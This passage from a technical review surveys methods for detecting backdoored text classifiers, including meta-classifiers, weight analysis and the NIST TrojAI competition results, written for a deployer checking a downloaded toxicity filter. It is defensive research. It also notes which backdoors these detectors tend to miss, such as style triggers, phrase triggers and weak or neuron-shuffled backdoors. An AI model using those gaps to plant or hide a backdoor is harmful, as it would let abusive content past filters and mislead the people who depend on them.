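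Zeng and colleagues also trained their film-review models on more data, using 67,349 texts, almost ten times as many as the 6,921 in PICCOLO's sentence-structure test. If "when you" is equally common in both sets, it appears about 29 times in the larger set's clean texts, compared with three times in the smaller set's. The model could learn from those extra examples that the opening words alone don't determine the label, which would leave PICCOLO less to find. But at the same poison rate, the larger set also contains more poisoned texts, so the effect may be small.

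The results are therefore compatible. A word search can catch a dynamic backdoor if the attacker's rewriting program keeps using the same words and the model learns to rely on them. The deployer can't know in advance whether this has happened, so a clean result from PICCOLO is much weaker evidence against a style backdoor than against a rare-word one. A direct comparison would run both methods, each with its full decision rule, on the same models with style triggers.

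### Later work on the problem

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still describes dynamic triggers as difficult to detect, citing Zeng and colleagues.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses an adapted version of CLIBE as a baseline for finding poisoned summarisation models, but this is not a replication of CLIBE. The researchers attached a sentiment or toxicity classifier to the summariser's output and altered only that classifier's weights. The suspect model stayed unchanged, so the test could not activate a rule hidden inside it. There was also no trigger to find, because the poisoned summarisers misbehaved on ordinary documents.

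*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a more recent method that uses the model's weights without running the model. It computes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary and puts one of the trigger phrase's own tokens first. It needs no clean texts and no collection of backdoored models for training. A sentence-structure backdoor that depends on "when" or "if" might conceivably show up in the ranking, but a style that the attacker can express in many different words has no particular token for the method to detect.

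## Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

A style backdoor may leave no word for a search to find, but planting it still changes the model's weights and some of its outputs. A meta-classifier learns to recognise such changes from examples. The deployer builds and uses one in four steps:

1. Train many reference models on the same task as the download, and plant a backdoor in about half of them.
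2. Convert each reference model into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the vector whether the model is backdoored.
4. Compute the same vector for the downloaded model and apply the classifier to it.

Most of the work in this method comes before the first model is checked, whereas trigger inversion needs a new search for every model. But the classifier gives only a probability that a model is backdoored, and it doesn't recover a trigger that a person could try out.

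### Outputs on learned queries

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang et al., 2019) introduces MNTD, which represents a model by its outputs on ten inputs, called queries. For a toxicity filter with two labels, these outputs form a vector of 20 numbers.

Random queries are a poor choice because a backdoored model responds to most inputs just as a clean one does. MNTD therefore learns the queries together with the meta-classifier. If *b*ᵢ is 1 when reference model *f*ᵢ is backdoored and 0 when it is clean, the training minimises

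Σᵢ loss(META(*f*ᵢ(*x*₁), …, *f*ᵢ(*x*₁₀)), *b*ᵢ).

META is a small neural network. The optimiser adjusts both its weights and the queries *x*₁ to *x*₁₀. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so the queries for text models are sequences of embeddings that need not match any real words. The deployer feeds them into the downloaded model in place of its own embeddings.

The attacker's trigger is unknown, so Xu and colleagues varied the backdoors in their reference models at random. For each backdoored text model, they drew a trigger of one or two vocabulary words, its position, a target label and a poison rate between 5% and 50%. They trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean models for each task.

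MNTD's ROC-AUC was 0.89 on small convolutional networks that classified film reviews. The researchers had trained the reference models on only 2% of the available training data, about 190 sentences. This is encouraging for a forum with a few hundred labelled comments, though so little data was enough partly because the networks used pretrained word embeddings. A version of MNTD designed to resist attackers who know the detector gives META random weights and learns only the queries. It scored 0.97 on the same task, so the detector's accuracy seems to come mostly from the queries.

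MNTD did much worse in a later comparison in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which reports an average accuracy of 58% on image classifiers from five datasets. Xu and colleagues had measured a ROC-AUC of at least 0.92 on two of those datasets. A badly placed cut-off could explain part of the gap, because accuracy, unlike ROC-AUC, depends on the cut-off.

### Outputs on thousands of ordinary phrases

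Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the learned queries with ordinary phrases. Their method, TABDet, inserts each of 62,599 five-word phrases from a Google Books collection into eight clean texts, once near the start and once near the end, so each model has to process about a million texts.

For each text, TABDet records the logarithm of the probability the model gives each label. In one example, a clean model gives the sentence "Today is really a good day" a value of −0.0001 for "positive", while a model backdoored with the trigger "really" gives it −5.94. The phrase list need not contain the exact trigger, because part of a long trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. When the researchers inserted two words from longer triggers, the share of texts that backdoored classifiers labelled correctly fell from 97%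 to 20%, compared with 2% for the full triggers.

Most phrases have no effect, so averaging the values would hide the few that do. Suppose 60 of the 62,599 phrases contain part of the trigger, and each lowers the value for the correct label from −0.1 to −6. The average falls by less than 0.01, but the value that separates the lowest 0.05% from the rest falls to −6. TABDet therefore keeps a set of quantiles, closely spaced at the two extremes and sparse in the middle, along with a histogram. The resulting vector is the same size for every model, so one detector can check models that classify texts, label names within a text or find answers to questions.

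Across these three tasks, TABDet's ROC-AUC was 0.94. Using averages instead of quantiles and histograms lowered it to 0.59, and using minimums lowered it to 0.56. The minimum probably fails because a single natural trigger can produce an extreme value in a clean model.

The researchers trained the detector on 210 TrojAI models, 60 of them text classifiers. On 68 other text classifiers it scored 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO. A detector trained on the 60 text classifiers alone scored 0.92, so reference models for other tasks helped. With a list of 24,267 two-word phrases, the score dropped to 0.78. The shorter list may not be the only reason, because a two-word phrase is also less likely than a five-word phrase to include part of a trigger.

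### Attention that moves to the trigger

An earlier study of BERT sentiment classifiers, *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), found that triggers draw attention away from the rest of the text. In some attention heads, most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token. One such head in a backdoored model focused on "brilliant" in a review that began "Brilliant over-acting", but switched to "entirely" when the researchers put that trigger in front.

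The researchers used the real triggers to test models trained on long film reviews. At least one attention head moved its focus from a separator, such as a full stop, to the trigger in 86% of the backdoored models and 1% of the clean ones. For shifts from a strongly positive or negative word to the trigger, the figures were 79% and 10%.

The shift explains only part of how the backdoor works. When the researchers disabled every head that showed it, accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The attacks had succeeded at least 97% of the time, so most triggered texts still got the wrong label.

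AttenTD, the detector based on this finding, doesn't need the real trigger:

1. Insert each of 5,486 neutral words into 80 clean sentences, cut to at most 16 tokens.
2. Keep the words that change at least 90% of the labels, and combine the five most effective words into phrases.
3. Flag the model if any of these words or phrases also draws the focus of an attention head.

The last step uses fixed thresholds instead of a trained meta-classifier. A head counts as focused if, in more than β sentences, more than a share α of the tokens have their largest attention weight on the same token. The researchers used an α of 0.4 and a β of 15 for three datasets, but 0.15 and 4 for short film reviews. To choose these thresholds for a new task, a deployer needs some models already known to be clean or backdoored.

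AttenTD's ROC-AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on 1,375 models from four datasets. That test was probably too easy, because the triggers and the 5,486 trial words seem to come from the same lexicon. AttenTD scored only 0.60 when Lyu and colleagues later ran it on the TrojAI text classifiers used to test TABDet.

The 2022 study also tested the BERT models with two meta-classifiers from image research. ULP, which learns its queries much as MNTD does, scored between 0.50 and 0.68. The other, which uses the gradients of the outputs with respect to random inputs, scored between 0.61 and 0.72. MNTD's good result on a small film-review network may therefore not carry over to BERT.

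### Statistics and patterns in the weights

A detector can also examine a model's weights without running the model. The simplest feature vector lists summary statistics for each weight matrix, such as the mean, the standard deviation, the largest value and the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute trained standard classifiers, such as random forests, on such statistics. The resulting detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on question-answering models, in a round that included no text classifiers.

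It is unclear why these statistics work. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin et al., 2024) found that in image classifiers, the average norm of the weight matrices, a measure of how large the weights are, separated backdoored from clean models no better than chance. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the norm of every matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms do contain some information, though not as an overall increase in size.

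Huster and colleagues' own method uses individual weights:

1. Subtract the weights of the public base model from those of each fine-tuned model.
2. Divide the differences in each tensor (a matrix or vector of weights) by their standard deviation.
3. Choose the 25 tensors that best separate backdoored from clean reference models.
4. Within these tensors, choose the 1,000 weights whose individual ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.
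5. Train a logistic regression on the chosen weights.

Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.503 in a clean fine-tuned model and 0.507 in a backdoored one. The raw values are almost identical, but subtracting the base weight leaves changes of 0.003 and 0.007. If the typical change in that tensor is 0.002, dividing by it gives 1.5 and 3.5. The division should also cancel some harmless differences in training, such as a higher learning rate that doubles every change.

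With so many weights to choose from, some will separate the clean reference models from the backdoored ones by chance. If BERT's 110 million weights contained no information about backdoors, about a thousand of them would still have a ROC-AUC above 0.75 or below 0.25 on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. The detector's accuracy therefore has to be measured on models that were not used to choose the weights.

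Comparing weights one by one makes sense only if each position has the same role in every model. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but not the model's behaviour, and training from random starting weights leaves the neurons in an arbitrary order. Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor, so (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7).

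Sorting the weights raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from scratch, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.81 for TrojAI's question-answering models. Those models all started from public language models, so their neurons were already in matching order and sorting only removed useful information. Most downloaded text classifiers are also fine-tuned, so it is normally better to leave their weights unsorted. But an attacker can shuffle the neurons before publishing a model, and the deployer would then have to match them to the base model.

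Another option is a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, such a function can have no terms up to the second power other than

*a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + *c* Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d* (Σ*x*ᵢ)².

This function ignores the order of its inputs and has four adjustable numbers however many inputs there are. With three inputs, a function that depended on their order could have 13. A TrojAI team at SRI International used this principle to build deeper networks that process whole weight matrices. Processing ten matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 weights took more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics card, and BERT has dozens of matrices about that size or larger. For most rounds the team used histograms of the weights instead. The histogram version scored 0.77 in the round that supplied TABDet's models, compared with 0.94 for TABDet.

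The table compares the methods on text models.

| Method | Input to the detector | Reference models | ROC-AUC on text models | Work for each download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Outputs on ten learned queries | 4,096 | 0.89, small film-review networks | 10 model runs |
| TABDet | Outputs with 62,599 phrases | 210 | 0.98, TrojAI text classifiers | About 1 million model runs |
| AttenTD | Labels and attention weights | Some, to set thresholds | 0.94–0.97 on its own BERT models, 0.60 on TrojAI's | At least 439,000 short model runs |
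| Linear weight classifier | 1,000 weights | 120 | 0.97, question answering | No model runs |

### The price of 100 reference models

According to Abad and colleagues, papers on backdoor defences almost never report how much computing the defences require. Xu and colleagues did report that training their 4,096 reference models for handwritten digits, each far smaller than a BERT classifier, took about 14 hours on one graphics card, at 12 seconds per model.

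BERT base has about 110 million parameters, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the deployer fine-tunes it on 25,000 comments of 128 tokens and goes through them three times. One model needs

6 × 110 million × 25,000 × 128 × 3 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations.

A graphics card that sustains 30 trillion operations a second trains one model in three and a half minutes. Training 100 models takes about six hours and costs about $12 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The 100 models fill 44 gigabytes of disk space. Training 4,096 models would take ten days and cost about $480.

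Computing the features can cost more than the training. On 50-token texts, TABDet's million runs take about six minutes per model on the same card, which adds ten hours and $20 for 100 models. The deployer also has to confirm that each planted backdoor works and replace the ones that don't.

For most organisations, the labelled data will be harder to get than the computing time. A forum that had 25,000 labelled comments might train its own filter and avoid the download. A forum without them could label comments with the downloaded filter, but the reference models would then copy that filter's mistakes.

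### When the reference models differ from the download

A meta-classifier learns to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using examples the deployer has made. Its predictions are reliable only if the downloaded model resembles those examples. The TrojAI competition used the same process to create its reference models and its test models, so contestants' detectors were scored under favourable conditions.

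The base model matters most for detectors that use weights. Huster and colleagues' classifier requires models with the same layers and tensor sizes, so a detector for BERT doesn't work on a RoBERTa checkpoint. Detectors that use outputs are less tied to a particular architecture. Xu and colleagues tested one, MNTD, on six architectures for telling dogs from cats, each time leaving the tested architecture out of the reference models. The ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90.

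Differences in the training data can also lower the score. When Xu and colleagues trained the reference models on a different collection of small photographs, the ROC-AUC for one type of backdoor fell from 0.92 to 0.83. For handwritten digits, a similar change lowered the ROC-AUC only from 0.998 to 0.988.

Differences in how the clean and backdoored models are fine-tuned could mislead the meta-classifier. If a deployer makes the backdoored models by training finished clean ones further on poisoned comments, every backdoored model will have had more training than every clean one. The meta-classifier may then learn to detect longer training instead of backdoors, and it would flag a harmless download whose maker had trained it for longer. To prevent this, the deployer should use the same range of learning rates, training lengths and dataset sizes for both groups.

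Detectors work fairly well on new triggers of a familiar kind. MNTD scored at least 0.89 on image triggers whose shapes were absent from its reference models, such as a heart or a watermark. A change from static to dynamic triggers is much harder to handle. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that TABDet can't handle style-transfer attacks. Adding style backdoors to its reference models might not help, because inserting five-word phrases doesn't change a text's style. Weight-based features don't have this limitation, but scores on TrojAI's static triggers don't establish whether weight analysis detects style backdoors.

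A deployer can estimate the risk that the detector will fail on unfamiliar models by leaving one kind of trigger or one fine-tuning recipe out of its training data, then testing it on models made with that trigger or recipe. If the score drops sharply, the deployer has little reason to trust the detector's result on a checkpoint from an unknown source.

### Working with few reference models

Fewer reference models are sometimes enough. MNTD worked well on two image tasks with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models. With just 20 models, Huster and colleagues' method with sorted weights scored above 0.95 on small clothing-image networks. These networks are much simpler than BERT, and Abad and colleagues found that results on simple image datasets often don't carry over to harder ones.

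Training the detector on clean models alone would save half the work and remove the need to guess the attacker's method. Xu and colleagues trained a version of MNTD this way, to flag any model that differed from the clean ones. It detected one type of backdoor in electricity-use classifiers almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on film-review classifiers.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 30 reference models in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, but their defender knows much more than a deployer does. The defender is a consumer protection authority posing as a customer of a company that trains models. It supplies a clean dataset, specifies the training recipe and checks whether the company has added a backdoor. The authority can follow the same recipe to train clean reference models, along with some backdoored ones.

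The authority then measures the distance between the company's model and each clean reference model, for example by comparing their outputs on a chosen set of inputs. The median distance is the model's score. To set the cut-off, the authority scores every reference model in the same way and maximises

*J* = share of backdoored models flagged + share of clean models passed − 1.

Suppose five clean models score 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9, and five backdoored ones score 1.7, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.1. Flagging everything above 1.5 catches all the backdoored models and passes four of the five clean ones, so *J* is 0.8. A cut-off of 1.9 passes every clean model but misses two backdoored ones, so *J* is 0.6 and the authority would choose 1.5. With five clean models, though, the measured false positive rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

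Berta and colleagues report that the best version of their method often separated clean and backdoored image classifiers completely. That version requires the company training the model to use adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small changes in its inputs. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint can't request that and doesn't have the clean training set. Any clean models the downloader trained would differ from the downloaded one for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and these differences could easily be larger than the effect of a backdoor.

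Distillation can produce a closer match to the download. The deployer takes a clean public base model, called the student, and trains it to copy the download's outputs on ordinary comments, which requires no labelled data. If the comments don't contain the trigger, the student is unlikely to learn the backdoor. The deployer can then insert thousands of phrases, as TABDet does, and look for ones that change the download's answer but not the student's.

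Ordinary copying errors will also cause disagreements, so the deployer should train several students from different random seeds. A phrase is more suspicious when the students agree with one another but not with the downloaded classifier than when the students disagree among themselves. None of the experiments above measured how often this comparison would flag a clean text classifier.

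## What the TrojAI text rounds measured

Most of the detection rates given so far come from researchers who tested detectors on models they had built or selected themselves. TrojAI is a stricter comparison because competing teams had to judge the same models without seeing them first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models and ran the tests. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 28 sets of models, covering images, malware detection and game-playing agents as well as text. Six of the sets contain a total of 6,882 BERT-type text models.

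### How the contest worked

For each round, NIST published a group of training models and said which had a backdoor, so that teams could build and calibrate their detectors. It kept the test models on its own servers and used them for the official scores. In most rounds it also kept a group of holdout models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test models. About half of all the models had a backdoor.

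Each team submitted its detector as a container, a file that packages a program with all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a virtual machine with one graphics card and no internet connection. The detector returned a probability that each test model was backdoored. The January 2022 round allowed 15 minutes of computing time per model, according to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*. This limit would have ruled out T-Miner, which needed at least 47 minutes.

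NIST kept the test models and had teams submit their detectors as code. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers given the models could have inspected doubtful ones by hand, whereas the programme wanted detectors that work without an expert. The drawback was that research code had to run unsupervised on somebody else's machine. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they got regular feedback on their performance on the test models.

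NIST set the cross-entropy target for the early rounds at 0.345, half the score of a detector that always outputs 0.5, and considered a round beaten when a team scored lower. Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC can favour different detectors. In a later round on PDF malware classifiers, one team's detector gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy in the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another version from the same team had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244.

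### The six rounds

The table gives the number of models in each round and the best scores on the test models. The named-entity models label names within a text.

| Round | Task | Training / test / holdout models | Triggers | Best ROC-AUC for trigger inversion | Best cross-entropy, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment of film and product reviews | 1,656 / 504 / 504 | Characters, words, phrases, sentences | 0.95 | 0.25 |
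| April 2021 | Sentiment of product reviews | 48 / 480 / 480 | Characters, words, phrases | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| May 2021 | Named entities | 192 / 384 / 384 | Characters, words, phrases | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 120 / 360 / 360 | Words, phrases | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| January 2022 | All three tasks | 210 / 420 / 420 | Words, phrases | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | 120 / 240 / none | Words, phrases | Not listed | 0.34 or lower |

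Purdue University's team, which developed PICCOLO and DBS, scored between 0.92 and 0.94 with trigger inversion in each of the first five rounds. Other teams had less success with the same general approach. Indiana University's team had the best result in March 2021, 0.95, but fell to 0.79 in April and scored between 0.75 and 0.84 in the next three rounds. The number of training models also fell in April, from 1,656 to 48, which may have made the cut-off harder to set.

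Trigger inversion did not score highest in every round. In September 2021, two detectors from the International Computer Science Institute, whose team worked on weight statistics, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.934. For August 2023, Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion result but report a ROC-AUC of 0.987 for one detector from Purdue's team.

NIST reduced the number of training models to encourage detectors that need few examples. The later rounds are closer to a deployer's situation because a forum is more likely to train 48 reference models than 1,656.

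The two sentiment rounds also differ from a typical download in where the backdoor can be. NIST left the pretrained language model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output, so the backdoor was entirely in that classifier. The saved models from April 2021 average 19 megabytes, compared with about 440 for a complete BERT base model. Someone who publishes a toxicity filter has usually fine-tuned the whole network, so a backdoor could be anywhere in it. TrojAI's best evidence on text classifiers of that kind is the sentiment part of the January 2022 round, whose files average about 250 megabytes.

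### Wrong labels in March 2021

Reese and colleagues left the March 2021 round out of their analysis of what makes a model hard to judge because some of its "clean" models were poisoned and the teams solved the round almost immediately.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look worse. Suppose that 10 of the 252 test models labeled clean had a backdoor, and that a perfect detector gave every backdoored model a probability of 0.99 and every clean one 0.01. NIST would have counted the 10 correct detections as false alarms. The detector's ROC-AUC would have been 0.98 instead of 1.0, and its cross-entropy 0.10 instead of 0.01.

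A meta-classifier trained on backdoored models mislabelled as clean may miss similar models elsewhere. The March scores of 0.94 and 0.95 are therefore less reliable than those from the other rounds, and could be too low or too high.

### The mixed round of January 2022

According to NIST, each model in the January 2022 round performed sentiment classification, named-entity recognition or question answering. None summarised texts, although Reese and colleagues discuss the round under the heading "Summarization". The "summary" in the round's name apparently means that it brought the earlier tasks together. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022), the official record of the test data, lists the same three tasks but gives the number of test models as 210, while the round's own page and the final report both give 420.

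The round used 17 trigger configurations, four of them for sentiment models. One flipped the label wherever the trigger appeared. Another worked only if the trigger was in a particular part of the text, such as the first half. A third affected only one class, and the last combined both conditions. For triggers, NIST chose words such as "standard" and phrases such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany" so that they would be less jarring than a random string.

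NIST also added spurious triggers, which are trigger words that have no effect. It placed some in the wrong part of the text and some in the training data of clean models. A detector that only recognised an unusual phrase in the training data would therefore have flagged clean models.

Conditional triggers were harder to plant. Sentiment models built on DistilBERT never quite reached an F1 score of 0.95 on triggered texts, the level NIST normally required, when the trigger depended on position. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) NIST lowered its requirement to 0.9 to include these models. An attacker has the same difficulty but can accept a backdoor that works less often.

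### Which models were hard to judge

NIST's researchers fitted a decision tree to each detector's right and wrong answers to find which properties in the models' training records best predicted a mistake. They normally included only detectors that had judged more than half of the models, with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, but they lowered the ROC-AUC limit to 0.8 for September 2021. Their averages are therefore better than a typical submission would have achieved.

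The researchers' counts also make it possible to estimate how many models the selected detectors caught and wrongly flagged with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Round | Detectors | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 8 | 85% | 8% |
| May 2021 | 16 | 77% | 7% |
| September 2021 | 11 | 84% | 12% |
| January 2022 | 25 | 82% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 10 | 77% | 10% |

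These detectors had average ROC-AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94, yet they missed between 15% and 23% of the backdoored models. The April figures are the least complete, covering about 312 of 480 models per detector, so some detectors must have returned no usable answer for many models.

The next table shows some of the properties associated with more mistakes. It gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct. Only backdoored models have triggers, so for a trigger property this is the percentage of backdoored models with that property that the detectors caught.

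| Round | Property | Models with it | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | At least 94 passes over the training data | 81% | 89% |
| April 2021 | Training accuracy of at least 89.5% | 84% | 91% |
| September 2021 | F1 of at least 87.5 out of 100 on clean texts | 74% | 86% |
| September 2021 | Phrase trigger | 77% | 89% |
| January 2022 | Phrase trigger in a sentiment model | 65.6% | 84.8% |
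| January 2022 | Phrase trigger in a named-entity model | 32.1% | 85.9% |
| August 2023 | Low training loss | 78% | 91% |

The sentiment models with phrase triggers are the closest match to a toxicity filter, and good detectors missed about a third of them. The comparison group of "other models" includes all the clean ones, but excluding them makes little difference, since the detectors caught about 85% of the remaining backdoored models. They caught fewer than half of the named-entity models with phrase triggers, which is worse than a coin toss.

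Both of these groups are small. The 32.1% comes from 414 verdicts by 25 detectors, so it covers only about 17 models. The sentiment figure covers about 24. Reese and colleagues give margins of error of roughly four percentage points, which would be right if every verdict were independent. But 13 of the 25 detectors came from Purdue's team and nine from another, and detectors from one team tend to fail on the same models, so the true margins must be considerably wider.

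Longer triggers were harder to detect in only some rounds. In May 2021, the detectors caught only 47% of the models with one type of single-word trigger but judged 90% of the other models correctly. In August 2023, the type of trigger made no noticeable difference. In PICCOLO's own results on the two sentiment rounds, it missed more phrase triggers than single-word triggers in both, which agrees with the January finding.

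The effects of training are also inconsistent. In the January 2022 round, detectors were right 97% of the time about models trained for 26 or more passes and 84% of the time about the rest, but the first group contained only about three models. Reese and colleagues write that a low F1 score on clean texts made detection less accurate in that round. Their figures show a difference of three percentage points in that direction for the test texts, but the opposite for the validation texts, where detectors correctly judged 93% of the models with F1 scores below 76.8 and 82% of the rest.

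NIST's entry requirements suggest an explanation. Sentiment and named-entity models needed an F1 score above 80 to enter the round, while question-answering models could enter with 68 if built on DistilBERT and 73 if built on a small version of ELECTRA. Nearly all the low-scoring models were therefore probably question-answering models, so the comparison may reflect the task more than the quality of the model. The April 2021 round had a single task, so its results are more relevant to a text classifier. They suggest that well-trained, accurate models are somewhat harder to judge, which matters because an attacker who wants people to download a model has good reason to make it accurate.

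Architecture and source dataset usually made little difference to how accurately the detectors judged models. In August 2023, however, they judged 94% of MobileBERT models correctly but only 74% of those built on a small version of RoBERTa.

Two groups of researchers disagree about the effect of adversarial training. It had almost no weight in the decision trees for April 2021. A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory searched the same round for possible causal links and concluded that the settings for adversarial training might affect the best detector's scores. Neither analysis was a controlled experiment, because NIST had not varied one property at a time.

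### Tuning a detector to one round

A detector can do well in a contest by learning the peculiarities of one round's models. Reese and colleagues tested for this with image classifiers by running detectors from three rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's detector from December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue's team improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

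The researchers also tracked successive versions of the detectors that teams submitted in February 2021. Purdue's second, third and fourth versions did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two groups, and was the first to beat the round. None of the detectors they examined did much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams did not seem to have learned the test set through repeated submissions.

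The text rounds give less cause for confidence. For the detector with the best cross-entropy on the April 2021 test models, cross-entropy rose from 0.255 on the test models to 0.296 on the holdout models. For the best detectors in later rounds, it rose from 0.307 to 0.436 in September 2021 and from 0.326 to 0.391 in January 2022. (The January figures cover only detectors with results on both groups.) The increase was small in May 2021, and in March the best detector on the test models did slightly better on the holdout models.

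In September 2021 and January 2022, no detector in the comparison reached the target of 0.345 on the holdout models. The best scores were 0.399 and 0.391. All five of the leading detectors from September did worse on the holdout models than on the test models, so the holdout models may have been harder. Or months of feedback from the test server may have led the teams to settings that suited the test models. Choosing the best of many submissions also favours those that were lucky on the test set.

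NIST warns in *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, that the cross-entropy scores apply only to the dataset on which a detector ran, and that the results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". A deployer who picks the winner of the April 2021 round can expect good results on models made by NIST's April 2021 procedure, but has to test the detector separately on other models.

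### Combining detectors from several teams

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. If three detectors each classify about 85% of models correctly, a majority vote is correct for about 94% of models when their mistakes are independent, but only about 85% when they always fail on the same models.

Reese and colleagues report an experiment with two ways of combining detectors. The simpler one is a weighted sum,

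combined score = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability from detector *i*. The fitting method, known as LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which removes detectors that add little. With *w*₀ = 0 and weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.82. The alternative was a support vector machine, a more flexible method that used all the detectors.

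The researchers fitted both combinations to the detectors' outputs on the test models, so only the holdout models provide a fair test. The table gives the cross-entropy on both groups of models, where lower is better.

| Round | Best single detector, holdout | Weighted sum, test → holdout | Support vector machine, test → holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.241 | 0.161 → 0.152 | 0.087 → 0.179 |
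| April 2021 | 0.296 | 0.166 → 0.343 | 0.240 → 0.337 |
| May 2021 | 0.322 | 0.226 → 0.221 | 0.180 → 0.188 |
| September 2021 | 0.399 | 0.253 → 0.483 | 0.334 → 0.701 |
| January 2022 | 0.391 | 0.330 → 0.487 | 0.304 → 0.605 |

Both combinations did better than the best single detector in March and May 2021 and worse in the other three rounds. Reese and colleagues write that the combinations also did better on the April holdout models, but their figures contradict this. The support vector machine's 0.701 in September is slightly worse than answering 0.5 for every model.

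The failures occurred partly because the detectors were too similar. In the text rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.86, and every round had at least one pair that agreed almost perfectly. Many of the detectors were successive versions from the same team, so the combination often counted essentially the same result several times.

The Johns Hopkins researchers avoided some of this repetition by taking only each team's best submission. They used a set of decision trees to combine them and tested the result by cross-validation, which means fitting it to four fifths of the test models, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. Cross-entropy fell from 0.256 to 0.146 in April 2021 and from 0.307 to 0.191 in September 2021, but only from 0.303 to 0.256 in January 2022. These results look much better than those on the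 holdout models, but they all come from test models that the teams had already used for feedback, so cross-validation can't show whether the detectors themselves had become too specialised.

A separate study, using an image round and the April 2021 sentiment round, found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. This is a reason for deployers to pair methods that rely on different evidence, such as trigger inversion and weight statistics, instead of running two versions of the same search. Deciding how much weight to give each method still requires reference models, and simply flagging a model when either method flags it would increase false alarms.

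### Backdoors that often fail to activate

NIST normally discarded models whose backdoor didn't work reliably. In the August 2023 round, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 both on clean questions and on questions with the trigger. But an attacker may be content with a weaker backdoor. If a trigger gets one abusive comment in four past a forum's filter, and each attempt is independent, someone who posts ten has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. A weaker backdoor also needs fewer poisoned examples and might leave fainter traces in the model.

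Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested this with models that NIST had trained for the August 2023 round but rejected. These models still answered clean questions well, but their F1 scores on triggered questions were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. The researchers measured how well each detector submitted up to March 2024 separated these weakly backdoored models from the round's clean ones.

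Detection was only slightly worse than on the original test models, with the median ROC-AUC falling by less than 0.05. The scores of the detectors that had done best on those models did not fall more than the others. A deployer therefore can't assume that a backdoor is reliable or that it is undetectable.

The result may not apply to classifiers, because the models tested answered questions. The models also came from failed attempts to plant a strong backdoor. An attacker who aimed for a weak one might use less poisoned data and leave less to detect. When the institute repeated the test on TrojAI's first round of large language models, detection worsened much more.

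### Attacks and models that the rounds left out

The text rounds used only static triggers, so their scores don't show how well any of these detectors would find a dynamic one. The image rounds did include a rough equivalent, a colour filter applied to the whole picture. In the September 2022 image round, detectors were more than 20 percentage points more accurate on backdoored models triggered by such a filter than on those triggered by a small patch. It would be risky to assume the same holds for text detectors that search for a fixed string.

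Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds concentrated on simple attacks and that the programme did only limited work on advanced ones. They list adaptive triggers and cryptographically protected backdoors among the remaining problems. The teams tested their detectors on models from NIST's general procedure, and no attacker studied those detectors and trained a new model to evade them.

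The range of classifiers was also narrow. Every whole-text classifier in the text rounds sorted English reviews into two sentiment classes. NIST removed three-star reviews from the March and April data, which left only texts with a fairly clear opinion. Toxicity is less clear-cut, and a few offensive words can legitimately change the label, as in GRABBD's false alarms.

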